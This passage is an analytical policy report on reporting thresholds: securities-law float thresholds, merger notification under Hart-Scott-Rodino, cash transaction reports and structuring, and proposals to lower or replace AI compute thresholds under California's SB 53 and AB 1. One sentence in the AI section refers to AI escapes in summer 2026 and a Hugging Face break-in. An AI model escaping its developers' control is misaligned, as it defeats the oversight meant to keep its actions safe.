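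That may help explain why Gao and colleagues found that companies near $75 million cut investment, while Ewens and colleagues found no significant change at any of the three thresholds. The difference matters for policy because a cancelled factory is a loss to the economy, whereas somewhat more debt mostly affects the company's own finances. Small companies that struggle to borrow could account for some of the cuts, but the studies also used different samples and comparison groups, so the reason for the disagreement remains uncertain.

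### A smaller estimate

Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, found much less avoidance. Dharmapala fitted a curve to float figures from company filings for 1993–2015 and detected no bunching before 2003. Afterwards, there were 151 more observations between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,121 expected. Almost all of the excess came before 2010.

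By this method, companies shrank by at most $1.2 million, not $20 million. In the formula from the example above, $1.2 million implies a compliance cost of only about $550 a year. That cannot be right, because section 404 added over $100,000 to a typical small company's audit fees. Dharmapala explains why such a conversion is unreliable. Companies may not bunch below the threshold because complying costs little or because avoiding the rules costs a lot. The costs of managing float are hard to observe, so researchers cannot tell from the bunching alone which is true. Even so, he thinks the modest numbers cast doubt on claims that the rules are a large burden.

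The two studies also cover different periods. Ewens and colleagues measured bunching at $75 million in 2003–2007, when avoidance was at its height. The bunching later disappeared, which is surprising because Congress made the exemption from the auditor's report permanent in 2010, making it more valuable to stay below the threshold. The most likely explanation is that compliance had become cheaper once auditors had learned the work and the initial shortage had passed.

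### When avoidance is likely

Companies could manage their float in many ways, from borrowing to reclassifying some shareholders as insiders, whose shares do not count. Revenue is harder to adjust because a company that turns away sales loses the profit on them, so SB 53's revenue threshold is harder to avoid than its compute threshold. AI developers control their training compute more precisely than companies control their float, because compute does not change with share prices. If developers were avoiding a compute threshold, their models would probably form a sharp spike just below it rather than a bulge.

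A company that can control whether it crosses a reporting threshold has a motive to stay below it only if complying costs more than avoiding the duty, as it did under section 404 for a company with a float of $80 million. Greenhouse gas reporting probably costs most factories too little to provide that motive.

A company also has more reason to stay below a threshold if all the requirements begin there. In the example, the dollar that brings its float to $75 million costs the company $122,000 a year. If the requirements increased gradually between $60 million and $120 million, each extra million dollars of float would cost about $2,000 a year, and hardly any company would shrink to save that, but the law would be more complicated. A company that cannot reduce the total a threshold measures may still be able to split it into smaller amounts, a common tactic with cash payments.

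Even companies willing to manage their float may not stay below a threshold for long. Ewens, quoted by Columbia Business School, says that managing float takes time and energy, and that a company whose goal is to grow is "going to cross that threshold eventually".

### The SEC's proposal to raise the threshold

On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting far more companies from the auditor's report, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). Only "large accelerated filers" would need the report, and the float threshold for that category would rise from $700 million to $2 billion. To qualify as one, a company would also need to have been filing reports for at least five years. The $75 million threshold would no longer matter for section 404. It had already become less important in 2020, when the SEC exempted companies with a float below $700 million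 and revenue under $100 million from the auditor's report.

Two reasons for the proposal are that the categories have become complicated and overlap, and that the number of public companies has fallen. HSF Kramer's *The SEC proposed simplification of filer status* (2026) reports that the SEC accepts that many companies would disclose less, but believes the benefit of more companies going public would outweigh this. The evidence for this benefit is weak. Ewens and colleagues estimate that regulatory costs explain only about 7.3% of the decline in new listings, and think the growth of private funding is a more likely cause.

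The SEC estimates that its proposal would put 80.8% of public companies in the lighter category, up from 64.6% now, according to Mondaq. The share of market value outside that category would fall much less than the share of companies, because value is concentrated in the largest companies. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Streamlined Filer Status Categories* notes that when the SEC created the $700 million threshold in 2005, companies above it made up nearly 95% of the value of the American stock market. But fraud may not be as concentrated in the largest companies, and small companies tend to have weaker internal controls.

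Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler categories but told the SEC not to adopt the proposal as drafted. Companies in the lighter category could go without the auditor's report, leave risk factors out of their periodic reports, and disclose less about executives' pay. Georgiev objects that Congress meant such exemptions to help new companies temporarily, and that the SEC would make them the permanent default.

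Some evidence suggests that the exemptions harm the companies that use them. Divakaruni and Jones (2021) compared newly listed companies before and after they lost the 2012 exemptions. Once the companies had to disclose more, they invested less but used their capital better, and their market value rose relative to their assets. A fall in investment after a disclosure rule is therefore not always a loss, since some of the abandoned projects may have been bad.

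The proposal would use the average share price over ten trading days, according to *More Big News* (2026), which would make the size test harder to manipulate because a fall on a single day would matter less. But the test would be easier to manipulate in another way, because a company would enter the top category only after two consecutive years above $2 billion and could stay out by falling below that level every second year. It would also have more to gain from staying out than a company at $700 million has now, because more of the requirements would begin at the same threshold.

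The comment period ended in July, and the SEC does not appear to have adopted the proposal since. In November, it changed a separate size category, raising the limit for a "small" investment adviser from $25 million to $1 billion of managed assets (Almazora, 2026, *SEC finalizes $1B small-entity threshold for RIAs*). About two-thirds of registered advisers now count as small, up from about 3%. The change gives them no exemption, but the SEC has to consider how new rules would affect small advisers when it writes them.

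## Merger notification and the effect of raising a threshold

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the government of large mergers before completing them. In 2001 Congress more than tripled the reporting threshold in a single step, and economists have studied what companies did afterward. Like AI developers' reports under Executive Order 14110, merger notices are confidential and concern something a company has not yet done. But the officials who read merger notices can also go to court to stop the merger.

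### Notice before a merger

Since 1914, American law has prohibited mergers that may substantially reduce competition, but for decades companies did not have to report their mergers. Competitors merged quietly, and by the time the government found out, they were very hard to separate. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, writes that when El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential competitor in one market, the government's challenge took 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times.

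Under the 1976 Act, the buyer and seller both file with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ), and then usually wait 30 days. If either agency wants to know more, it can issue a "second request" for documents, which extends the wait until 30 days after both companies have complied. It can then negotiate changes, such as the sale of some shops or factories, or ask a court to block the merger. According to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*, companies that fail to file or to wait risk a penalty of up to $53,088 a day.

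Companies generally have to file a merger notification only if the deal is worth more than $133.9 million, the 2026 threshold. Deals involving smaller companies can be exempt up to $535.5 million, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *2026 HSR Thresholds Announced* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) puts the share of American deals that must be reported at about 15–20%.

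The threshold determines who has to give notice, not which mergers are legal. If the only two clinics in a town merge, the deal may be illegal even if it is worth just $5 million, and the agencies can challenge it before or after it closes. The price of a company is a poor proxy for its power over customers, which depends on how many alternatives they have. Congress exempted small deals because it believed that only very large mergers could do enough harm to deserve attention.

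### What happened after 2001

In February 2001, the value at which companies generally had to report a deal rose from $15 million to $50 million. The FTC received 1,187 filings in fiscal year 2002, down from 4,926 in 2000. Part of that drop reflected the end of a merger boom, so the drop alone does not measure the new threshold's effect.

*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) separates newly exempt deals from larger ones that companies had to report throughout. The yearly averages below come from its online appendix (Wollmann, 2018).

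| | Newly exempt, 1994–2000 | Newly exempt, 2002–2011 | Always reportable, 1994–2000 | Always reportable, 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 1,732 | 5 | 1,240 | 950 |
| Investigations | 160 | 12 | 286 | 250 |
| Mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 | 1,536 | 1,271 |

Investigations of newly exempt deals fell by over 90%. The rate dropped from about 7.5 investigations per 100 of these mergers before 2001 to fewer than one afterwards. For larger deals, it hardly changed, going from 19 to 20 per 100. The figure of 12 is partly an estimate, because Wollmann lacked the FTC's count of investigations into unreported deals and doubled the DOJ's instead. Even a large error in that estimate would still leave a steep fall.

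The agencies could legally have investigated as many small mergers as before, but they evidently learned of most of them too late or not at all.

Companies also changed which mergers they attempted, though this is harder to see because the total number of newly exempt mergers fell as the boom ended. Wollmann compared mergers between companies in the same industry, which he treats as competitors, with other mergers. Companies that do not compete have little to fear from a merger review, so a higher threshold should hardly affect them. Competitors might also have become more eager to merge after 2001 for an unrelated reason, so he made the same comparison among larger deals, whose reporting duty had not changed.

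Invented numbers show how this works:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly exempt, competitors | 800 | 760 | −5% |
| Newly exempt, others | 1,200 | 900 | −25% |
| Always reportable, competitors | 500 | 400 | −20% |
| Always reportable, others | 1,000 | 800 | −20% |

Among the newly exempt deals, mergers between competitors fell by 20 percentage points less than other mergers. Among the larger deals there was no such gap, so the estimated effect of the exemption is 20 points. Someone who looked only at the first row would see a small fall and conclude that the exemption had not encouraged anyone to merge.

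Wollmann estimates that raising the threshold led to 324 more mergers between competitors each year. The estimate falls to 235 without deals above $150 million, and to 241 without the software industry. Among the smaller deals, mergers between competitors and other mergers rose and fell together until 2001, then diverged. Any other cause would need to have started that year and affected only small deals between competitors.

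Stapp accepts the method but objects to the term "stealth consolidation" because it implies harm that the study did not measure. The study's industry categories are far broader than real markets. For example, a funeral home in Ohio and one in Oregon are in the same industry but do not compete. This probably makes the estimate too low, since it puts harmless mergers in the group expected to respond to the threshold. The lack of evidence on harm is a more serious problem. Wollmann himself wrote that the findings "do not on their own advocate for one policy over another", because the extra mergers might have been harmless and the agencies could spend the time they saved on other cases.

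### Dialysis clinics

Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* examnes about 4,000 changes of ownership at American dialysis clinics between 1996 and 2017, chosen because harm from mergers would show up in patients' medical records. Dialysis patients need treatment several times a week, so they go to a clinic near home, and a local market may contain only two clinics. A clinic is worth $3–5 million, so for most of the period a company could buy a competing chain of a dozen clinics without notifying the FTC. Only about half of the changes of ownership were reportable.

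Wollmann calculated how much each purchase would increase concentration in its local market, using a standard index:

increase = 2 × buyer's market share × seller's market share

A merger raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, by twice the product of the merging firms' percentage shares. If two of ten equal clinics merge, the increase is 2 × 10 × 10 = 200 points, and if two of three equal clinics merge, it is about 2,200. For reportable purchases, the FTC forced a sale to someone else in almost no cases when the increase was tiny, but in nearly 90% of cases when the market would have become highly concentrated. For exempt purchases, it almost never forced a sale, even when the buyer gained a local monopoly.

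Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, largely sets dialysis prices, so clinics compete on quality. After exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration, the yearly survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and the share of patients hospitalised rose by 4 points from 64%. The average clinic has 39 patients, according to Wollmann's 2020 working paper of the same title, so a 2-point fall means about four more deaths every five years at a clinic of that size.

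National chains also tend to cut quality at clinics they buy, whether or not they already own one nearby. Wollmann accounts for this by comparing purchases that removed a close competitor with purchases that did not. He also found no decline in quality linked to concentration after reportable purchases, presumably because the FTC had blocked the ones that would have caused it.

Finally, he used a model of the industry to estimate what would have happened if companies had had to report every dialysis merger. The benefits, mostly longer lives, came to about $2.1 billion, and the extra cost to the government was $10 million. The calculation leaves out the companies' own costs, but these would have had to be enormous to change the result. If each of the roughly 2,000 exempt purchases had required two filings of 37 hours each, the FTC's estimate for its traditional form, the work would have cost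 $74 million at $500 an hour, not counting filing fees.

### Why notification deterred mergers

Even before 2001, the agencies blocked only about 13 mergers a year across all sizes. Yet the exemption led to hundreds more mergers between competitors each year. Most of the programme's effect therefore came from deals that companies never proposed because they expected an investigation. Counting only the mergers the government stopped would have missed nearly all of that effect.

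Confidential reports can therefore change conduct, even though private greenhouse gas reports did not measurably do so. Merger notices probably have more effect because officials read them before the deal closes and can sue to prevent it. The officials who received the Commerce Department's AI survey had no such power.

Hospitals are an exception to Wollmann's findings. Brand, Garmon and Rosenbaum (2023), in *In the Shadow of Antitrust Enforcement*, used government records of which mergers had been reported to study 558 hospital mergers from 2009 to 2016. Prices rose by about 5% on average, with no detectable difference between reported and unreported mergers. If notification had helped the agencies stop the most harmful mergers, prices should have risen less after the reported ones. Brand and colleagues suggest that insurers, which pay hospitals' bills, may have warned the agencies about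 harmful unreported mergers. That would fit the dialysis results, since the sale of a small clinic is much easier to miss than a hospital merger. But reported mergers that received a second request raised prices more than other reported ones, so the agencies also let some harmful deals through after identifying them as suspicious.

### Avoiding attention

A company could try to escape review by pricing its deal just below the threshold. The Act forbids structuring a deal to avoid review, and Wollmann could not test for it across the whole economy because buyers and sellers like round numbers. He found 293 deals at exactly $50 million, but only five to ten in each of the narrow price bands on either side. In the dialysis data, he found no bunching of deals just below the threshold.

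Kepler, Naiker and Stewart disagree. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021), a summary of their research on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they conclude that companies do manipulate deals to avoid scrutiny. They also found that product prices rose afterwards, as did the share prices of the buyers' competitors. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* similarly finds higher stock returns for both buyers and their competitors after unreported mergers than after reported ones. A merger that only made the buyer more efficient would normally hurt its competitors, so these gains suggest that investors expected weaker competition.

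Companies also became more secretive. Wollmann found in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* that after 2001 the number of deals with undisclosed prices grew by nearly 50% relative to those with published prices. When a deal doesn't have to be reported, the agencies may be able to learn of it only through publicity. Barrios and Wollmann (2022) estimate in *A New Era of Midnight Mergers* that publicly traded companies left $2.3 trillion of mergers undisclosed between 2002 and 2016. So the higher threshold also reduced the public information that the government might have used in place of the missing reports. The 2019 study had to leave out deals without a published price, so it probably missed many of the mergers it was designed to find.

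### The cost of harmless filings

Most merger filings do not lead to an investigation. In the 2025 fiscal year, companies reported 2,006 transactions. The agencies opened an initial investigation into 9.7% of those they could fully review and issued second requests for 2.1%. Second requests were rarer near the threshold, with four among the 542 deals worth less than $300 million, compared with 20 among the 618 worth over $1 billion. The low numbers could mean that notification deters bad deals or that smaller deals are mostly harmless, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

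This objection recently succeeded in court. The FTC introduced a longer form in February 2025, which it expected to raise the average preparation time from 37 hours to 68. A year later a federal court in Texas struck the form down, according to the Congressional Research Service. The court noted that 92% of reported deals prompt no investigation, so nearly all the companies answering the extra questions would be of no interest to the agencies. It also found that the FTC had not identified a single illegal merger that the new form would have prevented in 46 years. The FTC has appealed.

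Examples of mergers that the agencies missed are a poor measure of deterrence, because deterred mergers are never proposed and so leave no record. This argument supports requiring notification more than it supports a longer form. The agencies already learned of upcoming mergers from the old form, and Wollmann's evidence concerns what happens when they don't know about a merger. He suggests a simpler form for small deals, which would allow a lower threshold without imposing the full cost of filing on the deals it newly covers.

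### A threshold that rises with the economy

The 2001 amendments also provided for the threshold to change automatically. Since 2005 the FTC has adjusted it every year in line with gross national product (GNP), the total income of a country's residents and businesses:

new threshold = $50 million × latest GNP ÷ GNP in the base year

The Hart-Scott-Rodino reporting threshold rose from $126.4 million in 2025 to $133.9 million in 2026, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Revises Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2026* (2026). Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026) notes that the threshold tends to rise every year except in recessions.

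Indexing keeps the threshold current without repeated votes in Congress. Without it, inflation and growth would push a growing number of ordinary deals above the threshold. The index is also a published statistic that no merging company can influence, whereas a compute threshold that followed the AI frontier would depend on figures from the developers it regulates.

However, indexing preserves any mistake in the original number. GNP includes real growth as well as inflation, so the threshold rises faster than prices, and a company can buy more clinics each year without reporting them. A merger in a town with two dialysis clinics is no less harmful because the national economy has grown. The formula keeps the agencies' workload manageable but doesn't account for where the harm occurs.

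### Deals below the threshold

The agencies look for unreported mergers in the news and hear about some from customers and competitors. Only two of their 18 enforcement actions in the 2025 fiscal year concerned unreported deals, although at least 80% of all deals are unreported. Larger mergers are more likely to be harmful, so missing information does not entirely explain the imbalance.

The FTC has tried to get that information in other ways. In 2020 it ordered five large technology companies to disclose a decade of acquisitions. In 2021 it resumed requiring some companies that had attempted anticompetitive mergers to seek its approval for future deals of any size in the same markets. Several states have created their own notification programmes for healthcare, and Washington, California and Colorado now have programmes covering all industries.

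Some deals avoid notification because of their form. In a "reverse acquihire", one company hires another's key employees and licenses its technology without buying the company. The agencies asked for public comments in March 2026 on whether the rules should cover these deals.

A buyer can also acquire many small competitors one at a time. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, which follows industries for two decades after the 2001 change, associates that change with a shift towards deals within the same industry and by repeat buyers. It also associates the change with larger deals, which an exemption for small ones does not obviously explain. In 2023 the FTC sued over anaesthesiology practices that had been acquired one at a time in this way, and Wollmann lists the suit among policy responses to his research. By then the practices had a common owner, so the government again had to try to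 undo mergers after they had happened.

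## Cash transaction reports and the splitting of payments

Banks in the United States must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. A customer can avoid a report by splitting one large deposit into several smaller ones.

The rule comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Congress wanted reports that would be highly useful to investigators but left the details to the Treasury, which set the threshold at $10,000 in a 1972 regulation. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes this history. The rule now also covers casinos and money-transfer businesses. A report identifies the person who made the transaction and anyone they were acting for. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) keeps the reports in a database that investigators can search by name.

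Cash use is a weak indicator of crime. Drug dealers and tax evaders use a lot of cash, but so do grocers, restaurants and petrol stations, the businesses that appear most often in the reports. Homeland Security officials told GAO that the reports largely reflect lawful activity. The rule also misses much crime, because a criminal's $5 million wire transfer doesn't trigger a cash report.

### Adding transactions together

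A depositor can stay below the cash reporting threshold just by splitting a deposit over two trips to the bank, whereas a company near the $75 million threshold in securities law has to borrow or shrink. In 1987 the Treasury responded to this splitting by requiring banks to add related transactions together. The current regulation, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, requires a bank to combine one person's transactions at all its branches during a business day, but to count cash in and cash out separately. The table assumes the bank knows that each transaction is by or for the same person.

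| Transactions | Amount counted | Cash report? |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits of $6,000 and $5,000 at two branches on Monday | $11,000 | Yes |
| Deposits of $6,000 on Saturday and $5,000 on Monday | $11,000 | Yes |
| Deposits of $6,000 on Monday and $5,000 on Tuesday | $6,000, then $5,000 | No |
| Deposit of $6,000 and withdrawal of $5,000 on Monday | $6,000 in, $5,000 out | No |
| Deposits of $6,000 and $5,000 at two different banks on Monday | $6,000 at one, $5,000 at the other | No |

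Two other rules cover some of these gaps. Splitting transactions to avoid a report is a crime called structuring, punishable by up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. Banks must also file a suspicious activity report if they think a customer is structuring. So the Monday and Tuesday deposits require no cash report, but could still lead to a suspicious activity report and a prosecution.

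A reporting rule that counts single events also needs a rule that adds related events together, as the EU's AI Act does with compute from different stages of a model's training.

The companion rule has to define which events are related, and this is difficult even for cash. Some banks told GAO that they record who is making a deposit for amounts as low as $500, but three large banks do so only above $10,000. If a courier pays $6,000 into one customer's account and $5,000 into another's, a bank with the higher threshold may be unable to connect the deposits, while one with the lower threshold can. Adding up too many transactions also causes problems. One large bank described reports naming more than 750 parties, and investigators said that such reports can combine unrelated transactions and make the money hard to trace.

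### Honest customers who split deposits

The law against structuring can also apply to people whose money is legal. Since Congress changed the law in 1994, prosecutors have only had to prove that a defendant acted to avoid the report, not that the defendant knew this was illegal, according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*.

A café owner with $14,000 in lawful takings deposits $9,000 on Monday and $5,000 on Tuesday to avoid a report that would give the government personal details. This is a federal crime, even if the owner has paid all the tax due. Making the same deposits because the safe holds only $9,000 is not a crime, but the bank may be unable to tell which reason the owner had.

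Many bank representatives told GAO that customers who are uncomfortable with the form cancel or split transactions. Banks filed over 500,000 suspicious activity reports in 2023 about apparent structuring below the threshold. The total does not show how many of these customers had committed another crime. Prosecution seems to be rare. TRAC's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a page of federal court statistics, shows four convictions for fiscal year 2026, though the count may be incomplete or leave out people convicted mainly of something else. An honest customer who splits a transaction is more likely to become the subject of a suspicious activity report in a government database than to be prosecuted.

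### What inflation did to the threshold

The Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 threshold for inflation. To keep the same purchasing power, it would have had to follow the consumer price index (CPI):

adjusted threshold = $10,000 × CPI now ÷ CPI in 1972

GAO calculated that $10,000 in 1972 was equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023. If prices have risen by about 3% a year since 2023, the figure is now about $80,000. The rule was written for very large cash payments, but because of inflation it now also covers smaller ones, such as the payment for a used car.

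Financial institutions filed 12.9 million cash reports in fiscal year 2002 and 20.9 million in 2023. GAO thinks inflation may have contributed to the increase, but software has also become better at spotting transactions that add up to more than $10,000. More recent figures combine cash reports with other kinds. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites 28.7 million reports under the Bank Secrecy Act in fiscal year 2025. If cash reports still made up about three-quarters of the total, the share GAO found, institutions filed about 21.5 million of them that year.

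Most of the reports are for amounts not far above the threshold. In 2023, a threshold of $20,000 would have eliminated 65% of the reports, or about 13.6 million, and a threshold adjusted for inflation would have eliminated at least 90%.

GAO calculated from FinCEN's figures that a cash transaction report costs about $3.40 to file, which would be $71 million for the 2023 reports. Some banks and credit unions agreed with that estimate, but others gave figures from $10 to $81 per report, which would put the total between $209 million and $1.7 billion.

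### The "crying wolf" model

Unnecessary reports can also make the useful ones harder to find. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) presents an economic model of how this happens with suspicious activity reports, which depend on the bank's judgement. In the model, banks have an incentive to over-report because the government fines them for failing to report a transaction later prosecuted as money laundering, but not for reporting a lawful one. A bank also cannot explain everything it knows in a short report, so investigators see only that it considered the transaction suspicious.

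Suppose 1,000 of a bank's 100,000 transactions are money laundering, and the bank checks each transaction with a test that is right 90% of the time. The test flags 900 of the laundering transactions and 9,900 lawful ones. One in 12 flagged transactions is money laundering, compared with one in 892 of those not flagged.

The bank then decides what to report. It does best to report a transaction if:

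chance of laundering × chance of discovery × fine > cost of reporting

Suppose a report costs $50 and the government discovers 10% of the laundering that the bank does not report. For a transaction that passed the test, the left side is 1/892 × 0.1 × the fine. This exceeds $50 once the fine is above about $446,000, so a bank facing a larger fine will report even transactions that look innocent. But if each check costs $9 and the fine is below $16,000, the bank saves money by not checking at all.

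| Fine | What the bank does | Reports | Laundering found in 1,000 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $16,000 | Checks nothing | 0 | 10 |
| $16,000 to $446,000 | Reports flagged transactions | 10,800 | 83 |
| Above $446,000 | Reports everything | 100,000 | 10 |

With the largest fines, investigators do no better than if they had picked transactions at random, and the bank has paid for 100,000 reports.

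Takáts suggests lower fines, a fine-free period for banks that report well, or a fee for each report. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole, since their purpose is to make each bank think before filing. The model also implies that fines should fall when money laundering becomes more harmful, because the government would then investigate more. More investigation by itself makes banks more likely to be caught and so more inclined to over-report.

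American data from the time fit the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report suspicious activity rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and the number of reports banks filed grew rapidly, but money laundering prosecutions fell after peaking in 1999. Takáts describes the evidence as scattered, and prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, such as investigators moving to terrorism cases after 2001.

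A later Italian study is more encouraging about enforcement. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections and found that inspections led them to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. This is compatible with Takáts's model, in which pressure improves reporting until it becomes excessive, a point the Italian banks may not have reached.

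The model applies less well to cash reports. A fixed rule requires banks to file them, so smaller fines would not reduce their number much. Investigators also mostly search the database for people they already suspect, and an irrelevant report about a grocer does little harm if nobody opens it.

### How many reports investigators use

Law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's search system to open only about 5.4% of the 167 million cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023. Even among reports filed in 2014, which had the most time to prove useful, agencies had opened just 7.6% by the end of 2023. These figures omit reports opened in some agencies' own copies of the database. When GAO included those copies for 2023, it found that agencies opened less than 3% of the decade's reports that year. The counts measure use imprecisely, since an investigator can download thousands of reports without reading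 them, or read a summary on the search page without opening the report.

In GAO's survey, an estimated 91% of agencies called cash transaction reports important to investigations or prosecutions, and 76% thought a higher reporting threshold would make it harder to fight crime. But 64% said they could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports instead.

The best case for keeping the threshold comes from IRS criminal investigators. In fiscal year 2025, nearly 67% of their investigations had a main subject who appeared in cash reports. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* adds that nearly half of the investigations opened that year had a main subject with a cash report below $20,000. Doubling the threshold would remove those reports. However, tax investigators often look into cash-heavy businesses, so many of their subjects would appear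 in the database even if the reports didn't help. The same investigators told GAO that about 35 cases a year began with a cash report between 2020 and 2022, or roughly one for every 500,000 reports filed.

Cash transaction reports may have some benefit even if no one reads them. Officials told GAO that criminals know about the rule and change their behaviour to avoid it, often by splitting payments, which makes them easier to notice. Similarly, much of the effect of merger notification came from deterring companies from proposing deals.

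The size of a transaction is also a poor guide to which reports are useful. In 2023 agencies opened 3.4% of the reports for more than $50,000 and 2.2% of those for less. The type of business filing the report made a bigger difference. Agencies opened 9.8% of recent reports from money-transfer and similar businesses, but only 2.7% of those from banks. A higher threshold would therefore save a lot of paperwork but remove many useful reports. Exempting more low-risk customers would be more precise, and some federal investigators support it. Banks can already exempt certain businesses, but large banks told GAO that claiming an exemption costs more than filing the reports.

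### Proposals to raise the figure

Congress ordered the Treasury to review the threshold by January 2022, but the Treasury had still not reported in July 2024. The *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), a House bill that a committee sent to the full House in March, would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. A Senate bill from October 2025 would do the same, according to *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape* (2025), from Sen. Kennedy's office.

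A $30,000 threshold would still be worth less than half the original after inflation. On GAO's figures for 2023, it would eliminate between 65% and about 90% of the reports. Adjusting it regularly would keep inflation from eroding it again. However, Homeland Security investigators told GAO that a higher threshold could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew the threshold. Changing it every five years would probably add to that difficulty.

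The threshold was still $10,000 in August 2026. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering a higher threshold that would also depend on how long a bank had known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A bank might report a $15,000 deposit from a new customer but not the same deposit from a restaurant it had served for twenty years. This would mean fewer reports on ordinary businesses, but it would also give money launderers a reason to buy long-established ones.

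## Proposals to move or replace the compute trigger

By December 2026, legislators and AI developers had proposed changes to the AI thresholds too: lowering them, basing the duties on the company instead of the model, and measuring something other than compute. None is law yet. Some go beyond reporting and would use the threshold to decide whose research the government may slow down.

### Lowering the number to 10^25

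California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would rewrite SB 53 and lower its threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25, the EU's threshold, according to Mowshowitz. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill on 7 December 2026. According to her summary of it, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the strongest duties would fall on developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. SB 53 instead uses a cutoff of $500 million in revenue.

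Both changes would close gaps in SB 53. AB 1 would cover a capable model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, and a company that has raised billions from investors but has no revenue would count as large based on its spending.

Developers would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and evaluators chosen by the state would work inside the large companies. The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would fall from 15 days to 24 hours, or to one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The bill would widen the definition of an incident to cover escapes like those of summer 2026. For such cases, this change matters more than the lower compute threshold, because officials had excluded the Hugging Face break-in as not severe enough.

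A lower fixed threshold would still go out of date. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency increases sixfold each year, and at that rate a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets only about fifteen months of progress.

Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsor the bill. Mowshowitz also lists employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who welcomed it, but this does not mean that their employers support it.

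A draft federal bill uses the same threshold of 10^25. David Sacks wrote in October that Anthropic had drafted the bill and that it was circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of his post. Sacks thought that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and harm startups.

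The word "eventually" makes this objection hard to dismiss. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, which many startups can afford, and computing keeps getting cheaper. But a spending condition like AB 1's would largely answer the objection, because a startup with a research budget of $50 million could train a covered model without taking on the heaviest duties.

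### How many models a fixed number would catch

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each threshold. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and that 30–40% of it would go to training models for release. They divided this training compute among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023, when models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the year's largest used about 90% of the total.

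They also tested a moving threshold, where a regulator could announce every three months that the rules apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest existing one. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Year | Total models above 10^25 by year's end | Total models above 10^26 by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
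|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two columns are running totals, and the last is a yearly count. By the median estimates, about 48 new models would pass 10^25 in 2028, while 15 would pass the moving threshold. The counts cover models worldwide, including some that developers will never offer in California or Europe.

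When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020–2023, the true counts all fell within its 90% intervals, but this is a weak check because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations is a reason to think the forecasts for that threshold are too high. The forecasts depend on outside estimates of compute and on the assumption that developers would keep putting most of their compute into very large models.

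The moving threshold would give a regulator a steady workload, but it has two serious faults. One developer could move it for everyone, and it could exempt new models as dangerous as those it used to cover. If the largest model had taken 5 × 10^26 operations to train, the rules would start at 5 × 10^25. If a rival then trained a model with 3 × 10^27, they would start at 3 × 10^26, and a new model trained with 10^26 would no longer be covered. The merger threshold is set by GNP, which one company cannot move in this way.

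The other fault is that the threshold rises as developers use more compute, even as better methods make smaller models more capable. If the largest training run has already reached 10^27 operations, as Sacks suggested, the moving threshold would now be 10^26 and would miss the same Claude models that SB 53 misses. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the case for a moving threshold depends partly on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

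### Basing the trigger on the company

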